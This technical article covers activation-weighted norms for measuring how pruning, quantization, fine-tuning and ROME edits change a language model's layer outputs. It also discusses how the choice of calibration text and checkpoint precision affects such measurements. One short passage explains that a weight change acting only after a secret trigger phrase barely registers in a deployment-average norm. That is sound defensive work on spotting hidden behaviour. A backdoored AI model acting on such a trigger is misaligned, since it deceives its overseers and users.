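Given the same inputs, choosing which weights to prune across the whole layer produces the smallest total diagonal value, yet perplexity is better when Wanda chooses within rows. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models need a balanced pruning ratio across outputs, though they saw no similar trend in image classifiers. A low total for a layer can therefore be misleading, because a few outputs may have lost most of their weights. The diagonal entries of ΔW C ΔWᵀ give the mean squared change of each output separately, and they take no more computation than the total.

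The diagonal's main advantage is its size. For Llama-3-8B, the diagonals take about 3.4 MB, against 33 GB for the full matrices. The diagonal is also useful with little calibration text. With a single calibration sample instead of 128, Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B is still 7.66. SparseGPT, a pruning method that uses the inverse of the full matrix, degrades much more with so few samples.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, treat magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT as attempts to minimise the same quantity, tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ). Magnitude pruning replaces C with the identity matrix, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the full matrix. They tested how well sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into interpretable features, still worked after pruning. Across four models, magnitude pruning did the most damage and SparseGPT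 the least, in line with the theory. Perplexity results are less consistent. In Sun and colleagues' tests at 50% sparsity, SparseGPT beats Wanda on LLaMA-7B (7.22 against 7.26) but loses on LLaMA-13B (6.21 against 6.15). SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the full matrix alone.

The same division exists among quantizers. Xu classes GPTQ as a full-matrix method and AWQ as a diagonal one, and proposes versions of both that also weight each token by the gradient of the loss.

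### What the diagonal leaves out

With C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] as before, take the two one-row changes (1, −1) and (1, 1). Both have a diagonal value of 1 + 1 = 2. The full values are

- for (1, −1): 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2
- for (1, 1): 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8

The change (1, −1) subtracts one input from another that is nearly equal to it, so almost nothing reaches the output. The change (1, 1) adds the two inputs, and its effect is 19 times as large. Diagonal weighting gives both changes the same value because diag(C) is the identity in this example, which makes it no better than the Frobenius norm. In the rounding example, diagonal weighting would also rank nearest rounding ahead of GPTQ, with values of 0.32 and 0.52.

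For a matrix with many rows, the full value is

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σⱼ Cⱼⱼ‖dⱼ‖² + Σⱼ≠ₖ Cⱼₖ dⱼᵀdₖ,

where dⱼ is column j of ΔW. The diagonal value omits the sum over pairs of columns. That sum vanishes if the inputs have no average products (Cⱼₖ = 0) or if the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other. It is also close to zero if the entries of ΔW are independent random numbers centred on zero, since positive and negative terms then cancel. The diagonal is therefore a good approximation for noise-like changes, even when the inputs are strongly correlated.

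Training produces the opposite kind of change. After one gradient step on one example, the rows of ΔW are multiples of the input x, so all the pairwise terms are positive on that example. If the n coordinates of x are equal in size, the full value is n times the diagonal value. The diagonal value then understates the effect. It is the same as for a random change of equal Frobenius norm, although the two effects differ 64-fold in a layer with 4,096 inputs. A complete fine-tune combines many such steps on many examples, so the error is probably much smaller, but the diagonal value still understates the effect as long as the update remains aligned with the inputs.

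The diagonal value also depends on how the model is stored. Multiplying individual input channels by constants and dividing the weights to match doesn't change it, but rotating the inputs and weights together can. For C = diag(100, 1), a 45-degree rotation makes both diagonal entries 50.5. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose full values are 100 and 1, then both get the diagonal value 50.5. Some quantizers apply random rotations. As Xu notes, the rotated diagonal entries cluster around their average, so for such a model the diagonal value is close to a rescaled Frobenius norm.

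Papers also use different statistics for the diagonal. *Activation-Aware Weight Tensorization* (Beatini, Maronese and Rodolà, 2026) scales each input channel by its mean absolute value or its standard deviation. Sun and colleagues use the root mean square, which is the only one of the three that gives the diagonal of C. For example, a channel that equals 10 at every token has a root mean square of 10 but a standard deviation of zero. A channel that equals 100 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere also has a root mean square of 10, but its mean absolute value is only 1.

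### The Wanda score on fine-tuning changes

The evidence so far concerns pruning and quantization. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the Wanda score to fine-tuning. To store a fine-tuned model in less space, they keep the base model and only the entries of ΔW with the largest |ΔWᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖.

They compare this with keeping the largest entries of ΔW regardless of input, and with DARE, an existing method that drops a random share p of the entries. DARE multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the layer's average output the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K for four models fine-tuned for maths.

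| Model | Share dropped | Complete ΔW | Largest entries | Wanda score | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-llema-7B | 50% | 64.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| MetaMath-7B | 95% | 65.5 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 58.2 |
| Abel-7B | 95% | 58.3 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 37.3 |
| WizardMath-7B | 95% | 54.9 | 12.0 | 21.5 | 47.1 |

The Wanda score beats plain magnitude in all four rows, but by less than in ordinary pruning. Results are mixed on the smaller models BERT and RoBERTa. Wanda's score leads 92.4 to 84.9 for RoBERTa on a sentiment task with 95% of the entries dropped, but trails 80.7 to 82.8 for BERT on a sentence-similarity task with 90% dropped.

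MetaMath-7B keeps most of its accuracy with DARE and loses most of it when entries are dropped by Wanda score, which is surprising because DARE's errors have a much larger diagonal value. Those errors are independent and centred on zero, so their expected full value equals their expected diagonal value, which is p/(1 − p) times the diagonal value of the whole ΔW. At a drop rate p of 95%, that factor is 19. The entries dropped by Wanda score can't have a larger diagonal value than the whole ΔW, so DARE's expected diagonal value is at least 19 times theirs.

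The missing pairwise terms could explain this. If thousands of small entries in a fine-tuning change push the output the same way, removing them all removes a large effect that the diagonal value doesn't measure. DARE removes most of them too, but it scales up the rest to compensate. Computing the full value of each error would test this explanation. The explanation would also have to account for MetaMath-llema-7B, where DARE fails completely. The average entry of ΔW in that model is more than 20 times as large as in MetaMath-7B, and Deng and colleagues prove a bound on DARE's error that grows with the size of the entries. For output i, their bound depends on Σⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼxⱼ)², which is the row's diagonal value for a single token.

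Deng and colleagues also give a reason not to treat the Wanda score as a measure of importance. When they removed the part of ΔW that acts on input coordinate 1,512 in MetaMath-llema-7B, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 48%. The residual stream has massive activations at this coordinate, but the normalisation step greatly shrinks them before they reach the linear layer, so the Wanda score may rank these weights low. Doing the same to coordinate 1,415, which also has massive activations, left accuracy at 65.5%.

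### When the full matrix does worse

A test by Beatini and colleagues suggests that the full matrix is not always the better choice, even when there is enough memory for it. They compress weight matrices in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by replacing each matrix with a network of smaller arrays. The standard procedure minimises the Frobenius norm of the error, which leaves a gap in perplexity. Weighting the input channels first with a diagonal matrix closes 12–35% of that gap when they replace one matrix at a time.

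They then compared the diagonal with the full matrix in 81 cases. The full matrix gave the lower value of its own weighted objective in 80 of them, but the diagonal reproduced the layer's output better on held-out inputs in 53.

This result concerns choosing a weight change. An estimate of C from limited text contains errors, and an algorithm that minimizes the value under full weighting can choose a change that looks harmless only because of those errors. A diagonal has far fewer entries to estimate. Beatini and colleagues also argue that the full matrix mixes the input channels, which can fit poorly with the fixed layout of their smaller arrays.

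Neither problem applies to a fixed change measured on fresh text. The full value then equals the true mean squared effect on average over samples. If the sampled text also helped to determine ΔW, as it does in GPTQ, the measured value tends to be too low, so it is better to compute C from text that the compression method didn't use.

### The inverse in ROME

ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), uses C to change a layer's output for one input while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. It treats the down projection W as a memory that returns a value Wk for a key k. The key is the layer's input at the last token of the subject, such as the name of a building. ROME picks a new value v for that key, so the weight change ΔW must satisfy ΔW k = r, where r = v − Wk.

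Many matrices satisfy this condition. Meng and colleagues choose the one that best preserves a set of old keys K and values V. They assume that W is already the least-squares solution for these pairs, which makes the cross term between the old error and the new change zero:

‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖_F² = ‖WK − V‖_F² + ‖ΔW K‖_F².

Only the last term depends on ΔW, and it is proportional to tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. ROME therefore finds the ΔW with the smallest activation-weighted norm that achieves the edit.

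1. Introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output, and write the objective as ½ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) − Λᵀ(ΔW k − r).
2. Set the derivative with respect to ΔW to zero. This gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ, and so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ if C has an inverse.
3. Put this into ΔW k = r, which gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The update is

ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

and its weighted value is ‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update, so it doesn't matter whether one sums or averages over tokens. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text without subtracting the mean.

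Using the identity matrix instead of C gives the update with the smallest Frobenius norm, r kᵀ/(kᵀk), which points in the same direction as a gradient step on the single input k. For C = diag(100, 1), k = (1, 1) and r = 1, the identity gives the update (0.5, 0.5), while C gives approximately (0.01, 0.99).

| Update | ΔW | ΔW k | Squared Frobenius norm | tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Frobenius norm | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 25.25 |
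| ROME | (0.0099, 0.9901) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Both updates make exactly the requested change at k. ROME puts almost all of its weight change on the second coordinate, where other inputs have little energy. Its squared Frobenius norm is about twice as large as the other update's, but its mean squared effect on the layer's usual inputs is about 25 times smaller.

GPTQ's correction is a special case of the same formula. If k is the unit vector for coordinate q and r is the rounding error of the weight at q, the update is r times row q of C⁻¹, divided by the diagonal entry [C⁻¹]_qq. The remaining covariance-weighted squared error is r²/[C⁻¹]_qq. For C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], removing a weight of 1 leaves an error of 1 if the other weight stays fixed, but 0.19 if the other weight rises by 0.9.

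SparseGPT scores each weight by this cost after compensation, which is Wᵢⱼ²/[C⁻¹]ⱼⱼ apart from damping and a constant factor. Sun and colleagues show that this score becomes the square of Wanda's if one drops the damping and keeps only the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. The SparseGPT score assumes that the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate for pruning, so it doesn't measure the actual cost when they are left unchanged. This mattered little on LLaMA-7B. When Sun and colleagues pruned without compensation, perplexity was 7.41 with the SparseGPT score and 7.26 with Wanda's if they compared weights within rows, and 7.91 and 7.95 if they compared them across the layer.

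Replacing C with C⁻¹ in the trace is wrong because it gives the most weight to the directions that affect the output least. For C = diag(100, 1), the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have mean squared effects of 100 and 1 on the output, but tr(ΔW C⁻¹ ΔWᵀ) is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second.

The inverse gives a lower limit, ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), on the weighted value of any change that moves the output by r at input k. Dividing an edit's actual weighted value by this limit shows how much avoidable disturbance it causes. In the example, the ratio is 1 for ROME's update and 25.5 for the update with the smallest Frobenius norm. The number kᵀC⁻¹k also indicates how unusual k is. Its average over the inputs that produced C is n, the number of input coordinates. The higher it is, the less an edit at k has to disturb ordinary inputs.

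The limit is sensitive to errors in C, because inverting a matrix turns its smallest eigenvalues into the largest. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found second-moment matrices in Llama-3-8B that had no inverse. If k has a component along a direction with no energy, the limit is zero, which is the idea behind null-space editing. Frantar and colleagues also found that, in models with more than a few billion parameters, rounding errors almost always made repeated updates of the inverse go wrong in at least a few layers, and GPTQ then adjusted the remaining weights in the wrong direction. Damping and a more stable factorisation (the Cholesky decomposition) solved this for GPTQ, but when the limit is used as a measurement, the chosen damping can largely determine its value.

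### Which weighting to use

The full matrix is the right default for measuring a fine-tune, an edit or a GPTQ-style quantization, because training and error compensation both produce changes with coordinated entries. If memory is short, multiplying ΔW by the inputs directly avoids storing C. The diagonal is suitable for a first look at many layers, with the full value computed for some of them as a check. The ratio of the full value to the diagonal value indicates how the entries of a change combine. It is near 1 for noise, and in the correlated example it is 1.9 for the row (1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, −1).

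In the table, n is the number of input coordinates of a layer.

| Weighting | Form | Cost per layer | Use in measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Frobenius norm) | Σ ΔWᵢⱼ² | No data | Distance between two sets of weights |
| Diagonal, as in Wanda | Σ Cⱼⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ² | n stored numbers | First look at many layers; noise-like changes |
| Full, as in GPTQ's objective | tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) | n² stored numbers | Mean squared effect of any change on the layer's output |
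| Inverse, as in ROME | ‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k) | n² stored numbers and about n³ operations | Smallest disturbance that an edit at input k can cause |

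## Choosing which inputs to measure on

Computing C requires choosing a set of text, so an activation-weighted norm depends on both the weight change and the text chosen. The statement "fine-tuning moved this layer's output by 3%" is incomplete without a description of the text used.

No choice of inputs is neutral. Many compression papers use C4, a collection of filtered English text from web pages, but it contains little of what a chat model receives in use. Even the Frobenius norm, which uses no data, amounts to choosing inputs with equal energy in every direction.

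### How far two sets of inputs can disagree

Let C₁ and C₂ be the second-moment matrices of a layer's inputs on two sets of text. The squared activation-weighted norms of one change then differ by

tr(ΔW (C₁ − C₂) ΔWᵀ) = Σ δᵢ‖ΔW uᵢ‖²,

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of C₁ − C₂ and the δᵢ are its eigenvalues. δᵢ is positive where the first text has more energy and negative where the second has more. The difference is large when ΔW acts strongly along directions with a large |δᵢ| and the same sign. It can't exceed the largest |δᵢ| times ‖ΔW‖_F².

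Equal values don't prove that a change does the same thing on both texts, because terms with opposite signs can cancel. For example, with C₁ = diag(100, 1) and C₂ = diag(1, 100), the change (1, 1) has a squared norm of 101 on both texts, but almost all of it comes from x₁ on the first and from x₂ on the second.

Two covariance matrices can also look similar and still give very different values for the same weight change. Suppose C₁ = diag(100, 1) and C₂ = diag(100, 25). Both texts have most of their energy along the first axis, and the totals are 101 and 125. The change (1, 0) has the value 100 on both texts, but (0, 1) has the value 1 on the first and 25 on the second. Changes in low-variance directions are the most affected, because a small absolute difference in energy is a large relative difference there. The largest possible ratio of the second text's value to the first's is the largest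 ρ for which C₂v = ρC₁v for some nonzero vector v, which is 25 here.

Doubling ΔW quadruples the difference between the two squared norms but does not change their ratio. A mild compression and a severe one can therefore be equally sensitive to the data in relative terms, even when only the severe one changes the output noticeably.

A similar term appears in *CORP* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a method that removes parts of a network and uses linear regression to predict the missing activations from the remaining ones. Its bound on the error in deployment contains the error of the best possible linear prediction, a sampling error, and a term that grows with the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the centred calibration and deployment covariances. In a test on an image model, the share of the lost signal that the regression recovered fell by less than 0.01 on new images, even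 those from different classes. This was a mild shift because all the images came from ImageNet, and Zhang and Yang warn that performance may degrade under a strong one. When ΔW is known, the trace gives the exact difference, so the bound is unnecessary.

### Matching the inputs to the question

| Question | Inputs to use |
|---|---|
| Did the change have side effects? | General text unrelated to the purpose of the change |
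| What did fine-tuning teach the model? | Held-out examples from the fine-tuning data |
| How large is the effect in normal use? | A sample of deployment traffic, in its real proportions |
| Does the change matter on unusual inputs? | Rare or adversarial inputs, measured separately |

A high value on the fine-tuning data is partly expected, because each gradient step aligns ΔW with the inputs that produced it. Measuring on held-out examples shows how much of the effect carries over to similar text. If the value is much higher on the training examples than on held-out ones, part of the change is specific to those training examples.

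For the deployment mix, one can compute a separate matrix C_k for each kind of text and combine them afterwards:

C_mix = Σ p_k C_k,

where p_k is that kind's share of the tokens (not of the documents). The squared norms combine in the same way. If a change has a norm of 1 on prose and 5 on code, and code supplies 10% of the tokens, the squared norm on the mix is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. The norm is 1.84, whereas averaging the two norms directly would give 1.4.

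The same formula explains why a deployment average can miss hidden behaviour. Suppose a change has a norm of 20 on one token in 10,000, perhaps after a secret trigger phrase, and a norm of 1 on all others. The norm over all tokens is then 1.02. Someone looking for such behaviour has to measure the suspicious inputs separately, which requires some idea of what they are.

### Chat templates and the model's own responses

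A chat model receives conversations inside a template, which marks the start and end of each turn and often adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). A layer's inputs at these markers may be very different from its inputs at ordinary words. C should therefore be computed from conversations in the model's own template, with the usual system prompt, when the goal is to measure how a weight change affects the chat model in use. If one of the two checkpoints is a base model that was never trained on the template, it is also useful to measure on plain text.

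Any other processing that happens in deployment should also happen before measurement. *P4Q* (2026) compresses a vision-language model that discards some of its image tokens to save time. This changes the inputs to later blocks, so the method discards tokens the same way from its 128 calibration samples before collecting activations.

Prompts and responses need separate values too, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in reply to a short question, and an average over all tokens would then mostly describe the response. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) argues that calibrating on generic text such as C4 can give badly wrong estimates of which parts of a reasoning model matter, and proposes calibration that reflects the reasoning the model does while generating an answer.

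It also matters which model writes the responses. Text from the old model shows how the weight change acts on what the old model wrote. The new model may soon write different text, which would give its layers different inputs. Running the old model on responses from both models gives two values of C computed with the same weights, so any difference between the readings comes from the text.

Researchers already use text generated by a model as calibration data for compressing it. According to *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), Shin and colleagues first showed in 2024 that such text reduces overfitting to small calibration sets in pruning. In 2025, Williams and colleagues developed a systematic version that matched or exceeded Wikipedia and C4 on standard benchmarks. Ji and colleagues filtered generated text towards a target distribution of perplexity. Generated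 text is also convenient for measurement when the real traffic is private. But it shouldn't be the only source, because a model writing freely may rarely produce the languages, code or odd prompts that its users send.

In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) select calibration text with as many different words as possible and get better pruned models than with uniform random sampling. In measurement, such a sample is useful for looking for effects that would not show up with ordinary text. But it overrepresents rare words, so it can't give the average effect in normal use.

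### How much the data mattered in practice

Williams and Aletras (2023) made the earliest large comparison, in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They compressed nine language models with four methods, using ten separate samples from each of five English text sources, which produced 1,800 compressed models. The table gives mean zero-shot accuracy for LLaMA-7B, which scores 64.3% uncompressed.

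| Method | Worst source | Best source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 63.1 | 63.3 | 0.2 |
| SpQR, 4 bits | 63.8 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 52.2 | 52.7 | 0.5 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 52.0 | 54.0 | 2.0 |

GPTQ and SparseGPT both use the inverse of the full matrix, but the choice of source mattered ten times as much for SparseGPT. SparseGPT also lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points, compared with about one point for GPTQ. Wanda lowered accuracy by a similar amount to SparseGPT, but it uses only the diagonal of C, and its results varied much less.

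Samples from a single source also gave different results. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across ten samples of C4 used with SparseGPT. A difference in results between two corpora is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary between samples of the same corpus.

The five sources were all English, and differences between languages can be larger. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia in ten languages. Average perplexity was 21.6 with English calibration text, 24.9 with Swahili and 18.1 with equal shares of all ten languages. With AWQ, a diagonal method, replacing the English calibration text changed the average by at most about 0.35.

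Chimoto and colleagues looked for the cause in the first and last layers. GPTQ's inverse Hessians differed greatly between single-language calibration sets, although those for English and Chinese were relatively close. For AWQ, the same channels dominated in every language and only their peaks changed. This suggests that two languages can have similar diagonals of C but different correlations, so similar diagonal values on two corpora are weak evidence that the full values are similar.

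Calibrating on text in the same language as the test data didn't always produce a better compressed model. With GPTQ, perplexity on Swahili was 9.6 after calibration on Swahili, against 8.7 after calibration on English. The researchers note that activations in the Swahili calibration set covered a narrower range than those in the test data. Measuring the effect on Swahili still requires Swahili text, but the sample should be broad.

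Results for code and across languages also depend on how severe the pruning is. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* reports that models pruned using C4 as calibration data lose their coding ability at 60% sparsity, although an earlier analysis found C4 competitive for code at moderate sparsity. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) studies removing some of the specialised subnetworks ("experts") from models that send each token to only a few of them. English calibration data remained competitive across seven languages at moderate pruning, but fell behind faster when few experts remained.

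### When the data changes a ranking

Calibration data can also change which parts of a model seem important. ShortGPT removes whole transformer blocks, starting with those that have the lowest Block Influence. This score is one minus the average cosine similarity between a block's input and output vectors, so, like the activation-weighted norm, it is an average over chosen inputs.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) computed the order of block removal with three datasets: PG19, which consists of books, and MATH500 and AIME24, which consist of competition maths problems. The table shows the first five blocks removed.

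| Model | PG19 | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20, 17, 21, 18, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 17 | 2, 3, 1, 20, 17 |
| s1.1-7B | 16, 17, 15, 14, 18 | 2, 16, 15, 5, 17 | 16, 2, 15, 17, 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25, 27, 26, 24, 28 | 25, 24, 26, 23, 27 | 25, 23, 24, 26, 27 |

In Qwen3-8B, the middle blocks look most expendable on books and the early blocks look most expendable on maths, with no overlap between the top three for each. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changes, and its top ten blocks are the same on PG19 and MATH500, though in a different order. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised models are more sensitive to the choice of text, since Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B are both reasoning models, but three models are too few to settle this. Their main ShortGPT experiments also used the PG19 order, so they don't show whether the maths order would have preserved reasoning better.

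Two sets of inputs can rank blocks similarly overall and still lead to different pruning choices. Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, compared Block Influence on English with Hindi, Marathi and Tamil in three small models. The rank correlations with English were between 0.90 and 0.98, but scores in the late blocks were 21–56% higher for the Indian languages, enough to change which blocks scored lowest. When they removed six blocks from Qwen2.5-1.5B, they removed block 26 if they calibrated on English, but kept it and removed block 13 if they calibrated on any of the Indian languages. Perplexity in the Indian languages was 37–50% higher when they chose blocks using English scores than when they used scores averaged over English, Hindi and Marathi.

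When two blocks were removed from Llama-3.2-1B, using that average changed one of them from block 13 to block 14. This helped Hindi and Marathi but made perplexity on Tamil, which wasn't in the average, about 17.5 times as high. Both pruned versions were already badly damaged, so the exact factor means little, but the reversal is still a good reason to report each language separately.

### When the data should matter little

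The choice of calibration text has little effect on some methods. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) replace a run of blocks with one linear map, fitted by least squares to reproduce the missing computation. When they switched the calibration text from C4 to WikiText-2 for three 8-billion-parameter models at two pruning depths, average accuracy on nine tasks changed by at most 1.09 points. They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the specific calibration distribution.

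The test is narrow because both corpora are English prose. Accuracy may also be too coarse to show a difference. When Yun and colleagues increased the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B from 16 to 128 sequences, accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 60.0%, while average perplexity fell by 14%.

The result should also be stable for a mathematical reason. If the missing blocks compute a linear function, y = Mx, least squares estimates M as E[y xᵀ]C⁻¹ = M C C⁻¹ = M. C cancels, so any text that covers all input directions gives the same answer. The choice of text matters less as the true relation gets closer to linear.

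This argument applies to the fitted map but not to the measured size of a weight change. If y = 3x and the mean square of x is 1 on one corpus and 100 on another, least squares finds a slope of 3 on both. Changing that slope from 3 to 4 has a mean squared effect of 1 on the first corpus and 100 on the second.

The measured size is stable when C₁ and C₂ agree along the directions in which ΔW acts, or when ΔW resembles random noise. If the entries of ΔW are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the expected squared norm is ‖ΔW‖_F² tr(C)/n, which depends on the inputs only through their total energy, tr(C). RMSNorm fixes tr(C) at almost exactly n on any text before the gains are applied. For query, key, value, gate and up projections with folded gains, a noise-like change should therefore have about the same norm on prose, code and Hindi. A large difference between corpora in one of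 these layers indicates that the change has structure.

### Reporting several readings

A small table of values on different inputs is more useful than a single number. Relative output changes are the easiest to compare, provided the change in the numerator and the old output in the denominator come from the same text. The figures below are invented. They are for two changes to the same layer with equal Frobenius norms.

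| Inputs | Fine-tune on medical chats | Rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 2% | 6% |
| Code | 2% | 6% |
| Hindi web text | 2% | 7% |
| General chats, prompts | 3% | 6% |
| General chats, responses | 3% | 6% |
| Held-out medical chats, responses | 15% | 6% |

Storing the full C matrices for all six rows would take about 200 GB for Llama-3-8B. It takes less space to save the squared lengths of each token's change in output and old output, along with labels for the language, source and speaker. These numbers are enough to compute any row, mix or percentile without another pass over the text.

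Rounding has a similar effect across inputs, as expected of noise. The fine-tune has a much larger effect on medical responses than on anything else. This fits its purpose, but there are other possible explanations to check before concluding that the model has learned something about medicine.

1. Repeat the measurement on a second sample of medical chats. If the value drops to 5%, the first sample was too small or unusual.
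2. Compare the median token with the mean, in case a few tokens account for the high value.
3. Look at the numerator and denominator separately. The ratio also rises if the old output happens to be small on medical text.
4. Measure medical prose without the chat template, and general chats with the same system prompt as the medical ones. If only the second value is high, the change responds to the format and not to the subject.

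To find the source of the difference, one can take C₁ from the medical responses and C₂ from the general ones, and rank the eigenvectors of C₁ − C₂ by δᵢ‖ΔW uᵢ‖². The tokens with the largest components along the top few directions might be drug names, or they might be turn markers or a disclaimer that appears in every training example.

The low values in the other rows are good evidence that the weight change has small average effects in this layer on those kinds of text. They don't cover French, legal documents or long conversations, which would need separate rows.

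## Collecting the weights and input statistics without errors

An activation-weighted norm is computed from two weight files and a matrix C, and an error in the weights or in C can still give a plausible result. The weights are worth checking first, because if they come from the wrong checkpoints, changing the text used to compute C won't fix the comparison.

### Checking that one checkpoint descends from the other

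The simplest check is the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is the sum of their entrywise products divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is close to 1 after ordinary fine-tuning and close to 0 for models that started from different random weights.

Altaf ran this check on released models. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruct models, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for maths and code specialists, which had far more training. But the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its base model, over all 112 matrices. Its real parent seems to be the last checkpoint of a mid-training run, which the developers published only as a branch of the repository. The cosine with that checkpoint was 0.995.

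The difference between the unrelated checkpoints had singular values much like those of a real update, so its shape gave no warning. Its size does. If two matrices have equal Frobenius norms,

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F = √(2(1 − cos)).

A cosine of 0 gives a relative change of 141%. A cosine of 0.995 gives 10%, close to the 9.8% that Altaf reports for the real update.

A checkpoint closely related to the true base is harder to rule out. Two exploratory mid-training runs of the same model had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the fine-tuned checkpoint, which corresponds to a relative change of about 13%. Using one of them as the base would give a plausible number that included the differences between mid-training runs. It is best to test every candidate parent, compare the result with the model's documentation and record the exact revision.

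### Updates too small for bf16

Most released checkpoints use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring bf16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. A weight near 0.02 therefore rounds back to its old value unless an update exceeds half that spacing, about 0.00006.

Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. With η = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the step is 12 times too small to change a weight of 0.02 stored in bf16. A thousand steps in the same direction should add 0.005, a quarter of the weight's value, but the stored weight doesn't change because each step is rounded away.

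Half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values near a weight w is always between |w|/512 and |w|/256. Shiromani (2026) explains in *What a Weight Update Buys* that weights larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate therefore stay frozen. These made up 99% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 90–91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In Altaf's first runs, which also held the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. The measured update in such a run is mostly in the smallest weights, whatever the training data.

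The remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format, and convert it to bf16 only for computation. The master copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change the bf16 weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of bf16 weights were identical from one reinforcement-learning step to the next, although about 99% had nonzero gradients. When Altaf trained with fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged at the end.

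Saving the finished model in bf16 can still erase small changes. Shiromani repeated a released preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with an fp32 master copy. After the results were rounded to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights in two runs were identical to the starting checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the released model. A large share of zeros in ΔW may therefore reflect only how the developers saved the file, and doesn't prove that training lost the updates.

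Those zeros belong in the measurement if the model runs in bf16, but only the master weights can show what training did.

Rounding also adds noise to the entries that did change. If the errors are uniformly distributed within half a spacing, rounding one checkpoint shifts it by 0.11–0.23% of its Frobenius norm, and rounding two checkpoints independently gives a difference of 0.16–0.32%. The preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by less than half a percent, so rounding may account for much of the measured change.

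Altaf simulates the rounding errors of both checkpoints to see which parts of an update exceed them. The same simulation works here. We can draw an error matrix E and compare tr(E C Eᵀ) with tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ). The simulation overstates the noise where a weight barely moved, because both versions then round to the same value and the errors cancel.

Loading can introduce more rounding. The OLMo parent is saved in fp32 and its fine-tuned descendant in bf16, so a script that loads both in bf16 rounds the parent unnecessarily. Loading each file in its saved precision and subtracting in fp32 is safer.

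### How many tokens C needs

C is the average of x xᵀ over N tokens. Each x xᵀ has rank at most one, so C has rank at most N. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 input coordinates, at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero for any model. The inputs would therefore appear not to use thousands of directions, but most of these might turn out to be used in a larger sample of text.

Small eigenvalues remain too low even after N passes n. Suppose the inputs are independent and have an energy of exactly 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. Random matrix theory predicts this range for the eigenvalues of the estimated C:

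| Tokens | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 | 5.83 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 65,536 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 262,144 | 0.77 | 1.27 |

The bias comes from the search for eigenvectors. Among thousands of directions with similar true energy, the calculation picks out those where the sample happened to have little energy. The estimate of a large eigenvalue far above the rest is much more accurate, because no other direction has similar energy.

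A direction chosen in advance doesn't have this problem. For Gaussian inputs, the relative standard error of its estimated energy is √(2/N), or 4.5% with 1,000 independent tokens, whether the energy is large or small. The same reasoning applies to a ΔW that doesn't depend on the sample. A C of rank 1,000 can therefore give an accurate activation-weighted norm but be useless for finding an approximate null space or computing an inverse.

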